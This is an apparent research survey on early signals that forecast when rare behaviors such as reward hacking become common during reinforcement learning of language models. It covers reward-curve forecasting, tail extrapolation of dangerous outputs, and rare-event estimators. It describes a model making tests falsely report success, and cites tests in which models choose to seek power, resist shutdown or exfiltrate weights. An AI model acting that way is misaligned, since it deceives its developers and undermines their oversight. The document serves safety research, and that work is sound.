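# Early signals of rare or new behaviors during reinforcement learning of language models: how well they have predicted onset

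## What reward curves miss and how an early signal is judged

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it attempt a task, giving each attempt a numerical reward, and making the behavior that earned more reward more likely. Developers usually apply it to large language models after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and use it to improve reasoning in mathematics and programming. The model learns whatever raises the reward, which sometimes includes behavior nobody wanted. The best-known case is reward hacking, in which the model earns high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward without doing the intended task. For example, a model that has to write programs that pass a set of tests may find a way to make the tests report success on a program that does not work.

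A model might show such a behavior once in a thousand attempts for much of a run and then, some hundreds of steps later, in most attempts. With enough warning, a developer could repair the reward or stop the run. Researchers have therefore looked for early signals, which are measurements that forecast, while a behavior is still rare or absent, when it will become common. Some researchers use the model's outputs, such as the most extreme outputs in a small sample, the frequency of the behavior before training, or the length and variety of responses. Others use smaller trial runs (the idea behind SimHack), the geometry of the trained network, its internal activations, or behavior tests on each saved copy of the model.

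Developers can already forecast average reward with some success. Rare behavior is a different problem, and most of the difference comes down to arithmetic.

### How a training run proceeds

A training run consists of many small steps. At each step, the training system draws a batch of prompts and samples several answers, called rollouts, to each prompt from the current model. A checker then gives every rollout a reward. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code against tests. The optimizer changes the model's parameters to make well-rewarded rollouts more likely, and the next step starts from the changed model. At intervals the system saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, which the developers can examine later.

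*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup for training on mathematics. Each step used 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each, for a total of 768 rollouts, and the reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Every 100 steps, the researchers also tested the model on 1,000 held-out prompts, with 16 attempts per prompt.

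Many current recipes descend from group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which scores each rollout against the other rollouts for the same prompt. The score has the name "advantage":

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage pushes up the probability of every token in the rollout, and a negative one pushes it down. Clipping removes the incentive to move any token's probability very far in a single update.

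GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the rewards of the others in its group, so a success gets a larger advantage when fewer rollouts succeed. If 10 rollouts out of 16 succeed, each success has an advantage of about 0.77 and each failure about −1.29. If only one succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9, five times as large. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Because GRPO uses only the reward, regardless of how the rollout earned it, a hack that works where the other 15 attempts failed is reinforced as strongly as a group of this size allows. The same hack on an easy problem gets little or no reinforcement. A rare hack may also be absent from a batch by chance. At a rate of one in a thousand, a batch of 768 rollouts contains at least one hack only about 54 percent of the time.

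### Forecasting the average

Khatri and colleagues found that average reward, after an initial stretch, follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs slowly, then steeply, then levels off:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$C$ is the computation spent so far, in hours of GPU time, and $R_C$ is the expected reward at that point, which they measured as the share of successful attempts on the held-out prompts. $R_0$ is the starting level, and $A$ is the ceiling that the run approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation at which the run has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets the steepness of the curve. With $B = 1.7$, the value for their longest run, the run has made about 76 percent of its gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 91 percent at four times $C_{\text{mid}}$.

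To fit the curve, they tried a grid of values for $A$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$, solved for the best $B$ for each pair, and kept the combination with the smallest squared error. They usually left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training prompts, because reward rises almost linearly there.

The forecasts were good. On a model with eight billion parameters, a sigmoid fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours put the ceiling at 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65 by its end at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 7,400 steps. A power law, the usual choice of curve in pretraining, put the ceiling at 1.0 when fitted to the same 50,000 GPU-hours. On a larger model, a fit to 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. Three repeats of one recipe gave ceilings that varied by at most 0.015, and Khatri and colleagues adopted 0.02 as a reasonable margin of error. These results apply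 to stable recipes. A sigmoid has no term for instability, which appeared in their own starting recipe after about 3,500 GPU-hours.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, separately tested the sigmoid on a 14-billion-parameter open model, Qwen3-14B-Base. They fitted it to two runs through step 200, then continued both to step 350, nearly twice the computation. The predictions were reliable on mathematics, the main training subject, and brittle on coding and planning. They also fitted an alternative curve that is linear in the logarithm of computation and has no ceiling. Over the first 200 steps, the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. Afterwards, one run stayed closer to the straight line and the other levelled off as the sigmoid predicts, so even for averages, the early points did not settle which curve was right.

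### Why the average hides rare behavior

If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, mean reward equals the success rate. Suppose 60 percent of rollouts succeed legitimately, and a hack that always earns full reward then appears in one rollout in a thousand. If the hacks replace successes and failures in proportion to their frequency, only the 40 percent of hacked rollouts that would have failed gain reward, so mean reward rises by 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004. If the hacks replace only failures, mean reward rises by 0.001, the largest possible increase.

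Against this stands the sampling error, the ordinary scatter of a batch's mean from one draw to the next. For 1,000 independent rollouts it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{1000}} \approx 0.0155,$$

about 39 times the smaller figure and 15 times the larger. More rollouts help only slowly. The 16,000 validation attempts that Khatri and colleagues used bring the error down to about 0.004, still ten times a rise of 0.0004, and it would take some six million rollouts to make that rise stand out by two sampling errors. Their margin of 0.02 on the fitted ceiling is fifty times the rise.

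Looking for the behavior itself takes far fewer rollouts. A sample of 3,000 has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one hack. But someone has to inspect those rollouts and recognize a hack when they see one.

A hypothetical run shows how long average reward can stay uninformative. Suppose hacks start at 0.1 percent of rollouts and their odds double every 20 steps, while the other rollouts keep succeeding 60 percent of the time.

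| Step | Rollouts that hack | Rise in mean reward | Rise, in sampling errors of a 1,000-rollout batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0004 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 0.4% | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| 80 | 1.6% | 0.006 | 0.4 |
| 120 | 6.0% | 0.024 | 1.6 |
| 160 | 20% | 0.082 | 5.3 |
| 200 | 51% | 0.20 | 13 |

Hacking takes over a majority of rollouts by step 200, but mean reward stays within two sampling errors of its starting value for the first 120 steps. By step 160 the mean has clearly risen, but the curve does not show why. A real model is also getting better at honest work, so a developer could mistake a climb from 0.60 to 0.68 for honest improvement. Refitting the sigmoid at that point would only give a higher ceiling. When a behavior earns no extra reward, such as a dangerous output that accompanies a correct answer, mean reward may not change however often the behavior occurs.

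### Forecasts from the first fifth of a run

Khatri and colleagues mostly forecast their own long runs from about the halfway point, with dense measurements. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried the harder task of forecasting other people's runs from their beginnings. Their benchmark, Tea Leaves, contains 682 real training runs: 150 each from pretraining, fine-tuning on examples, and reinforcement learning, plus 232 community runs from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A forecaster receives the first 20 percent of a run's curve, along with the settings, a description and excerpts of the training code. It must predict the curve at eight later points, from 30 percent of the planned length to the end. Zhao and colleagues compared 11 language models with curve fitters and several other statistical methods.

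Curves of loss and curves of reward come in different units, so they needed a score without units. They took the crudest possible forecast, which repeats the last observed value forever, and divided each forecaster's average error on a run by the error of that crude forecast. They then combined these ratios across runs by a geometric mean, $R$, and defined the skill score as

$$S = 1 - R.$$

A perfect forecast has $S = 1$, the crude forecast of repeating the last value has $S = 0$, and anything worse than that is negative. In their worked example, the crude forecast has an error of 0.20 on each of two runs, while the forecaster being scored has errors of 0.05 and 0.30. The error ratios are 0.25 and 1.5, and their geometric mean is 0.61, so the skill is $1 - 0.61 = 0.39$.

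On reinforcement-learning runs, the best language model, Claude Opus 5, reached a skill of 0.43 (95 percent interval 0.33 to 0.51). The best curve fitter in the main comparison, LC-PFN, a network trained on synthetic learning curves, reached 0.13 (0.01 to 0.24). These scores cover 133 of the 150 runs. In the other 17, the curve never moved after the observed part, so the skill ratio would have a zero denominator. On the smoother loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning, the scores were close, at 0.66 for the best language model and 0.62 for LC-PFN. Rewards are so noisy that a forecast of no change is hard to beat. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did well on fine-tuning losses, scored −0.15 on rewards because it kept forecasting improvement that did not come.

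Part of Claude Opus 5's advantage came from the description and the code, without which its skill fell from 0.43 to 0.33. On 90 questions about reward curves, the error ratio of the curve fitter, LC-PFN, improved from 0.83 with a fifth of the run visible to 0.59 with half visible. This helps explain why these scores are modest while Khatri and colleagues obtained close fits. Their runs were also more stable, and their measurements averaged over many more attempts.

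Zhao and colleagues then matched 100 failed runs, drawn from all stages of training, with 200 healthy ones. Failure meant a collapse in reward, a jump in loss without recovery, numerical overflow, or a sharp rise in KL divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from a reference model. Given a stretch of log that ended 2 percent of the planned run before the failure, the strongest language models ranked a failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one about three times in four. When the log ended 10 percent of the run before the failure, they did so closer to two times in three, compared with one in two for guessing.

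A second trial was closer to practical use. Each monitor checked a run at up to four points and could raise one alarm. Zhao and colleagues set each monitor's threshold to allow one false alarm per five healthy runs. The best monitor, a set of decision trees that used statistics of the curve, detected 41 percent of the failures, and GPT-5.6 Sol detected 36 percent. A simple threshold on KL divergence detected 51 percent, but they rightly excluded it from the comparison because a KL criterion had defined 38 of the 100 failures. They call the general difficulty the "neural halting problem", by loose analogy with computer science.

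The decision trees flag one in five healthy runs, and whether that rate is tolerable depends on how common failure is. If 10 of 100 runs are going to fail, the trees flag about 4 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 healthy runs, so more than four in five alarms are false.

These failures were also breakdowns of the training process, and breakdowns like these should be visible in the logged curves. A run in which reward hacking takes over can have stable loss and rising reward, and could meet every criterion above. If the curves give little warning of a collapse, there is little reason to expect them to give more warning of reward hacking.

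### Scoring an early signal

Forecasting a behavior from a measurement takes more discipline than plotting the measurement next to the behavior's frequency and noticing that one moved before the other. Most of the rules for such forecasts come from *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a study of abilities that appear suddenly in small networks.

Onset is the first step at which a behavior's rate passes a stated threshold. The threshold should be an absolute rate rather than a fraction of the run's maximum, because the maximum isn't known until the run ends and a single late outlier can shift it. Lead time is the number of training steps between a signal's alarm and the onset, so it depends heavily on the threshold. In the invented run above, hacking passes 1 percent at about step 67, 10 percent at step 136 and 50 percent at step 199. A signal that fired at step 60 would have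 a lead time of 7, 76 or 139 steps, depending on which threshold is used. Two studies with different thresholds can therefore report very different lead times for equally good signals. A lead time is also of little use if it is too short to act on, as fifty steps would be for a developer who tests the model every hundred.

Lead time alone doesn't show whether a signal is good, because an alarm that always goes off at step 1 has the longest lead time possible. Exposing such an alarm requires runs in which the behavior never appears. The false-alarm rate is the share of those runs in which the signal fires anyway, so an experiment in which every run ends up hacking cannot measure it. If the signal never fires in five runs without the behavior, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 5 percent takes 59 such runs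 without an alarm. If a run stops shortly before the behavior would have appeared, an alarm in that run counts as false even though it may have been right.

The next step is to compare the signal with a trivial baseline. For whole curves, Zhao and colleagues used the repeated last value. For onset, there are at least two simple baselines. One predicts the typical onset step of earlier runs with the same settings. The other raises an alarm when the behavior's own rate crosses a threshold lower than the one that defines onset. In the invented run, an alarm at 1 percent requires no theory and gives 69 steps of notice before an onset at 10 percent. A signal that requires access to the model's internals, or days of extra computation, should give more notice than this alarm at the same false-alarm rate.

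Finally, whoever proposes the rule has to fix every choice in it before collecting new runs, then score those runs once. With a dozen candidate measurements, several ways of smoothing each, and a free choice of threshold, some combination will fit any set of past runs. Most language model experiments are too expensive to repeat on the scale this requires, so the evidence often falls one or two steps short of this standard, and its strength depends on which steps are missing.

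A signal's timing can correlate strongly with onset across runs and still give no warning. Suppose thirty runs develop a behavior at thirty different times. Any quantity that jumps when the behavior arrives will match the onsets almost perfectly without preceding any of them. This is a coincident signal, which detects the behavior but does not forecast it. Howe found a clear case, a rule based on training loss that ranked thirty runs by onset with a correlation of 0.977 but had a median lead of only 50 steps, for onsets that came after 5,650 steps or more. Correlation within a single run is even weaker evidence, because any two quantities that both drift upward over training will correlate even if they are unrelated. The excluded KL threshold in Tea Leaves had a similar problem, since it overlapped with the definition of the event. A coincident signal can still be used to stop a run, but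 it should not be counted as a prediction.

### Rare behaviors, new behaviors and behaviors without a name

A behavior's base rate is how often the starting model shows it before reinforcement learning. A rare behavior has a base rate above zero, so reinforcement learning has something to amplify, and a forecaster can count instances and estimate how fast the count will grow. A new behavior is one that nobody has observed in the starting model. Since there are no instances to count yet, a forecast has to rest on something else, such as a component skill that the behavior requires.

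Whether a behavior counts as new or only rare depends on how thoroughly the model was sampled before training. Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. They had a language model sort the answers by strategy, counting exhaustive search and an algebraic shortcut, for example, as different strategies. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. Yet 487 of the 3,840 answers after training, or 12.7 percent, used a strategy that appeared in none of the 16 earlier answers to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 answers before training compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 after training used binary search.

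Sixteen samples are too few to show whether those routes were new, and Cheng and colleagues do not claim otherwise. A route that the starting model takes once in a hundred attempts will be missing from a sample of 16 about 85 percent of the time, and zero out of 16 is statistically compatible with base rates up to 17 percent. They explain their results with a mathematical model that assumes a fixed library of strategies, where training changes only how often the language model picks each one. They show that this alone can broaden what a model solves in a large number of tries, since strategies that were too rare to turn up before can become more frequent. On a planning puzzle that the original model seldom solved, training on mathematics raised the success rate of a single attempt from 3.8 to 9.9 percent, and the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 percent.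 A good part of what looks new after training may therefore have been present at a low rate before. How much is an open question that matters for forecasting, because methods that start from a base rate can work only on behaviors that were already present.

Early signals also differ in whether someone must define the behavior first. Counting hacks, estimating a base rate and running a behavior test all require a description of the behavior and a way to recognize it. The resulting forecast is specific, so a developer knows what to repair, but behaviors that nobody thought of go unmeasured. Response length, the spread of next-token probabilities and the geometry of the loss need no such description and could in principle respond to a behavior nobody anticipated. But they also respond to many other things, including ordinary learning, so when one of them moves, a developer has to find out what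 changed. False alarms are the obvious danger with these signals, and they are hard to define because a run without the hack under study can still contain some other change that the signal correctly detected.

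## Extrapolating the tail: forecasting rare outputs from small samples

If a developer samples 1,000 outputs and none shows a dangerous behavior, the behavior's rate is probably below 0.3 percent, but the developer can hardly tell a rate of one in five thousand from one in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, studied this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They focused on deployment rather than training, where a model that passes a test of a thousand queries may later answer billions. They estimated each query's probability of producing the behavior, rather than only recording whether it did, and found that the highest probabilities in a sample grow fairly predictably as the number of queries rises.

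### From outcomes to probabilities

The elicitation probability of a query, $p$, is the probability that an output sampled for that query shows the behavior. Suppose the behavior is complying with a dangerous request, and $p$ is 0.0001 for one request and zero or close to it for another. A single sample from each will almost certainly show two refusals, although the requests carry different risks.

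When the behavior is one particular sentence, the developer can compute its probability $p$ in a single pass through the model by multiplying the next-token probabilities along that sentence. When many different outputs would count as the behavior, the developer has to sample responses to the same query repeatedly and count how many show it, which takes far more compute.

Let $Q_p(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues derive three measures of risk from it. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries, and their forecast of it is $Q_p(n)$ itself. Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold $\tau$, so it equals $1/n'$ for the $n'$ at which $Q_p(n') = \tau$. Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one output shows the behavior when each of the $n$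 queries gets a single output:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i).$$

All three depend on queries rarer than any in the test set, so $Q_p(n)$ has to come from extrapolation.

### A straight line through the ten highest scores

The extrapolation starts by converting each elicitation probability into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p).$$

The double logarithm maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, so every extrapolated score converts back to a valid probability. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in ten thousand has −2.22, and one half has 0.37.

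Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Jones and colleagues assume that for high scores

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

with $a$ negative, since fewer queries reach higher scores. They estimate $a$ and $b$ by ordinary least squares from the ten highest scores in the test set, and ignore the rest.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, the maximum of a large sample, suitably rescaled, follows one of three families of distributions under fairly general conditions. For the Gumbel family, the chance that the maximum exceeds $x$ is

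$$1 - e^{-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}} \approx e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}$$

when $x$ is large. The logarithm of the right-hand side is $-x/\beta + \mu/\beta$, a straight line in $x$, and the individual scores inherit a tail with the same slope. Why the Gumbel family and not one of the other two? Jones and colleagues argue by analogy with pretraining, where loss falls as a power of the computation spent, and they liken trying more queries to spending more computation. The analogy is only suggestive, so the case for the line rests mostly on how well it fits.

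To find the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, set $S$ equal to $1/n$:

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = aQ + b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}.$$

The printed formula in the paper has $\ln n - b$ in the numerator, which does not follow from the line before it and appears to be a slip of sign. Converting the score back into a probability gives a power law:

$$-\ln Q_p(n) = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}.$$

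Each tenfold rise in the number of queries therefore multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor. Suppose that one query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of at least 0.000001, and one in a thousand at least 0.0001. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or to two thirds of its value, and the forecast multiplies it by two thirds again for each further tenfold rise.

| Queries | $-\ln p$ | Forecast elicitation probability of the worst query |
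|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

Here $a$ is about −5.68 and $b$ is about −19.5. With these values, the printed formula gives 98.6 percent for the worst of 100 queries, but the measured value is 0.0001 percent, so Jones and colleagues cannot have used the formula as printed to get their reported results.

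On the same line, the aggregate risk for 100,000 queries is about 12 percent, seven times the risk from the worst query alone, because the small probabilities of many queries add up. At a threshold of 10 percent, the behavior frequency is about one query in 2.6 million.

The forecast is sensitive to its inputs. If the one-in-a-thousand probability were 0.0002 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 1.7 to 3.9 percent. At 0.00005 it would fall to 0.6 percent. A real fit uses ten points, which makes the forecast somewhat more stable, but those points are the highest probabilities in the test set and depend on which queries happened to be sampled.

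### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. Jones and colleagues removed any query that contained the key term of the answer. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how bad the worst query would be in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000, which stood in for deployment. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, mostly using the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per topic.

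The baseline method fits a normal distribution to all the scores, which is equivalent to assuming that $-\ln p$ is log-normal. It extrapolates from typical queries, while the Gumbel method uses only the extreme ones. The errors below are average absolute errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The rows on misaligned actions come from a further experiment.

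| Forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query, dangerous information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency, dangerous information | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous information | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst query, misaligned actions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behavior frequency, misaligned actions | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The worst-query forecasts for dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, and the reported average error is 1.7 powers of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method is usually close but sometimes very wrong, and a developer can't tell which forecasts are which because Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work. They also report that 86 percent of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor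 of ten, but this figure appears only in their introduction, and 900 is not among the test-set sizes they list for the experiments.

The Gumbel method was much more accurate with a larger test set. For a target of 10,000 queries, its error fell from 2.15 with 100 test queries to 1.29 with 1,000, while the baseline's fell only from 2.10 to 2.03. The method probably did worse with 100 queries because the top ten are then the top tenth of the distribution, which is too broad to represent the tail.

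For safety, underestimates are the worse mistake. The Gumbel method underestimated the worst query 34 percent of the time, and the baseline did so 72 percent of the time. Jones and colleagues compare these figures with an ideal of 50 percent, but the right comparison for the Gumbel method is about 63 percent, because at least one of $n$ random queries would exceed $Q_p(n)$ that often even if $Q_p(n)$ were known exactly. A rate of 34 percent therefore means that the forecasts run high. This agrees with another experiment, in which they used the forecasts to choose between two models for writing attack queries and found that overestimates grew as they extrapolated further.

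In a smaller test closer to real use, Jones and colleagues counted any output of Claude 3.5 Haiku that contained the key term, and estimated each elicitation probability from 100 or 500 sampled outputs. The worst-query forecast had an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 when the highest probability in the test set was used as the forecast. When a deployment query exceeded an elicitation probability of one half but no test query did, the method forecast the crossing 75 percent of the time. They don't report how often it forecast a crossing that didn't happen, which a developer would also need to know.

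The experiment on misaligned actions used multiple-choice questions in which one answer was to seek power, resist shutdown, or move the model's own weights or other important information outside. It varied the system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer gives a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then answered 107 questions under them. The forecast errors were tiny across all questions. They were larger on the questions that call for a forecast, where no system prompt in the test set had raised the probability of the misaligned answer above one half. On those questions, the method's error was 0.19 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. When Jones and colleagues averaged or otherwise combined ten questions at a time, the two methods did about equally well. They also caution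 that answers to synthetic multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

Every forecast in these experiments covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as its test set, and the test and deployment queries came from the same distribution. Real attackers change their queries when the old ones fail, and the method does not account for this.

### Queries and training steps

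All of these forecasts also concern how one fixed model behaves over many queries. Reinforcement learning changes the model at every step, and a developer wants to know what a later model will do with the same prompts.

In principle the method could be carried over. At each checkpoint $t$, a developer would fit $a_t$ and $b_t$, then extrapolate both to a later step and compute

$$Q(n, t) = -\frac{\ln n + b_t}{a_t}.$$

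This would work only if $a_t$ and $b_t$ drifted smoothly, and by more than the noise in a fit to ten points. The tail would also have to stay straight, and the queries would have to come from the same distribution throughout. With single prompts, the developer can easily keep the distribution fixed by giving every checkpoint the same prompts. This is harder when the model acts over many turns, because what it reads later depends on what it did earlier.

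The assumption that the tail drifts smoothly during training is doubtful. Reinforcement learning directly strengthens a hack only when the hack appears in a batch and earns a reward. A rollout that happens to find a rewarded hack at step 300 could shift the tail with no sign of it in the first 299 steps.

Even if the drift is smooth, the forecast is sensitive to its rate. If training multiplies $-\ln p$ by 0.9 every 100 steps, the query from the example with an elicitation probability of 0.01 percent passes 10 percent at about step 1,316. With a factor of 0.85 it would do so at step 853, and with 0.95 at step 2,703. A developer who measured again at step 100 would have to distinguish between probabilities of 0.040, 0.025 and 0.016 percent, which correspond to factors of 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95. In 100,000 outputs sampled for that query, the last two probabilities would give about 25 and 16 hits,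 too close to separate reliably.

There seems to be no published test of tail extrapolation across the checkpoints of a training run, so its lead time and false-alarm rate for predicting onset are unknown.

The method could still give a narrower forecast of when the behavior will first appear in training. If the average elicitation probability over the training prompts is one in a million and each step samples 768 rollouts, as in the setup of Khatri and colleagues, the first instance should take about 1,300 steps on average. This estimate assumes that the probability stays constant while the model trains on everything else.

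### Cheaper measurement of one checkpoint

Since 2025, several groups have worked on estimating very low probabilities with far fewer samples than plain sampling needs. Almost none of the outputs from plain sampling show the rare behavior, so measuring a rate of one in a billion to within 10 percent takes about a hundred billion outputs.

Wu and Hilton (2025) named the problem low-probability estimation and studied a simple form of it, in which the model always emits its most likely next token and the task is to estimate how often it emits a given token on random inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes the benchmark, which uses transformers of one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton obtained the true rates by running the models on about four billion random inputs from each of eight distributions.

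Two methods for estimating the probability that a model outputs a rare token search for inputs that produce the token, then correct for how unlikely those inputs are. For the rarest tokens, the search often finds nothing and the estimate is zero. Another method splits each of the model's activations just before the output into a part that points toward the token and a remainder. It then recombines parts from different inputs, so that $n$ inputs yield $n^2$ artificial activations. This avoids estimates of zero, but it treats the parts as independent when they are not, and in practice it overestimates the probability of the rarest outputs.

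Parulekar and Liu use splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one activation in ten passes the first level on the way to producing the token, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on for six levels, the token's probability is one in a million, but no stage requires finding anything rarer than one in ten. At each level, their algorithm discards the activations that fall short, copies the rest and perturbs the copies.

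Whether this beats the recombination method turns out to depend on how one scores errors. When over- and underestimates by the same factor cost about the same, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer one. Under the Itakura–Saito loss that Wu and Hilton used, the cost of estimating $p$ when the truth is $q$ is

$$\frac{q}{p} - \ln\frac{q}{p} - 1,$$

so a tenfold underestimate costs 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate 1.4. Under this loss the recombination method won, because its upward bias protected it from the costlier mistake. The loss is also infinite for an estimate of zero, so Parulekar and Liu propose a family of losses that stays finite and lets the user set the asymmetry. A developer watching for a dangerous behavior would reasonably prefer the biased estimator.

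Developers more often face a fixed prompt and a model that samples its answers at random. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, deliberately train a copy of the model to produce the rare event often, then correct for the change. If $P$ is the original model and $P'$ the altered copy, they draw $N$ outputs $y_i$ from the copy and compute

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{P(y_i)}{P'(y_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[y_i \text{ shows the event}].$$

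If half of the copy's outputs show the event, and each of those is two millionths as likely under the original as under the copy, the estimate is one in a million. The copy may learn to produce the event in one way and rarely produce it in other ways that the original would use. Those other outputs have very large weights but are rarely sampled, so the estimate is usually too low. A penalty on divergence from the original model limits this problem, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty's strength according to how uneven the observed weights are.

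This method can need far fewer samples than plain sampling. Yang and colleagues tested it on 319 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2, with probabilities down to one in a billion. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token. For tokens that appear in one in ten million to one in a hundred million of GPT-2's 50-token outputs, about 1,100 samples were enough to put 95 percent of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability. Plain sampling needed about 92 million samples for the same accuracy. Even including the training of the copy, the method used about 950 times less compute.

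For events that required three words in a given order, the method used as little as 1/35 of the compute of plain sampling, at a rate of about one in 800,000. The two methods used equal compute at a rate near one in 30,000. At a rate of 0.26 percent, training the copy made the method use about 60 times as much compute as plain sampling. For a hack that occurs once in a thousand rollouts, a developer would therefore do better to count occurrences in plain samples.

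The method also needs a smooth training signal that guides the copy toward the event. That signal is obvious for a token, but for a hack that unfolds over many commands, researchers would have to choose a stand-in, such as the probability of a command that the hack requires. Each copy is specific to one prompt, one event and one original model, so fitting a tail over 1,000 prompts could require training 1,000 copies at every checkpoint. Yang and colleagues used 38,400 outputs to train each of theirs.

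Weighted ensemble sampling, a method borrowed from physical simulation, requires no additional training. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues generate many outputs in parallel and pause at intervals to shift computation toward those that seem to be heading toward the rare event. For example, if four of 100 unfinished outputs look promising and each output has a weight of 0.01, the algorithm resamples those four into 50 copies with a weight of 0.0008 each and thins the other 96 to 50 with a weight of 0.0192 each. Each group keeps its total weight, so the final estimate, which is the total weight of the outputs that show the event, is unbiased. Selecting the wrong outputs as promising makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

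Efficiency depends heavily on how the guess is made. One test used a 33-million-parameter story-writing model and defined the rare event with a classifier of toxic text, at a rate of about one in 80,000. The best version grouped unfinished stories by the model's internal activations at first and by the toxicity score later, and was 2.16 times as efficient as plain sampling. Using the toxicity score throughout was only 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling, presumably because a story's first few words seldom show whether it will become toxic. Even the best version's individual estimates varied by more than the rate itself. The reference rate was also rough, since at that rate a million plain samples contain only about 13 hits.

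Liu and colleagues estimated how often particular harmful requests succeed on Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model. At a success rate of 2.6 percent, their estimates from 1,024 samples varied by 0.52 percentage points, about as much as estimates from plain sampling would. At a rate of 0.25 percent, they varied by 0.07 points, compared with about 0.16 for plain sampling. Each measured spread is based on five runs.

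Weighted ensemble sampling also lets people reuse old samples when they broaden the definition of a hack, which tends to change during a training run as they find new variants. The samples remain valid because every output comes from the original model. When Liu and colleagues re-estimated the rate at three lower toxicity thresholds after sampling, the error stayed between 1 and 14 percent. For two methods whose sampling was tuned to the original definition, the error grew from 16 and 20 percent at the first of these thresholds to about 60 percent at the lowest.

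### Why a better measurement is still not a forecast

These estimators could improve the inputs to a tail fit. Parulekar and Liu suggest combining theirs with the extrapolation of Jones and colleagues. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) suggest the same for their method, which samples rare completions by repeatedly rewriting the end of a text and keeping or rejecting each change. Either combination would extend a forecast to more queries. Forecasting later checkpoints would still require a rule for how the rate changes during training, which an estimate of a single model's rate doesn't provide.

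The estimators could more plausibly be used to make the simplest alarm, which goes off when the behavior's own rate crosses a low threshold, go off earlier. In the hypothetical run described earlier, the odds of hacking doubled every 20 steps. At that pace, the rate would take about 200 steps to rise from one in a million to one in a thousand, so an estimator that could measure the lower rate would give about 200 more steps of warning. But the pace may well be different at one in a million, when most batches contain no hack to reinforce.

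A lower threshold can also cause more false alarms. Language models assign some probability to almost any string of tokens, so a sensitive enough estimator will find a nonzero rate for nearly every behavior someone can describe, most of which training will never amplify. The experiments with these estimators all used fixed models, so they did not measure the false-alarm rate for a threshold of one in a million.

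## How often the behavior occurs before training

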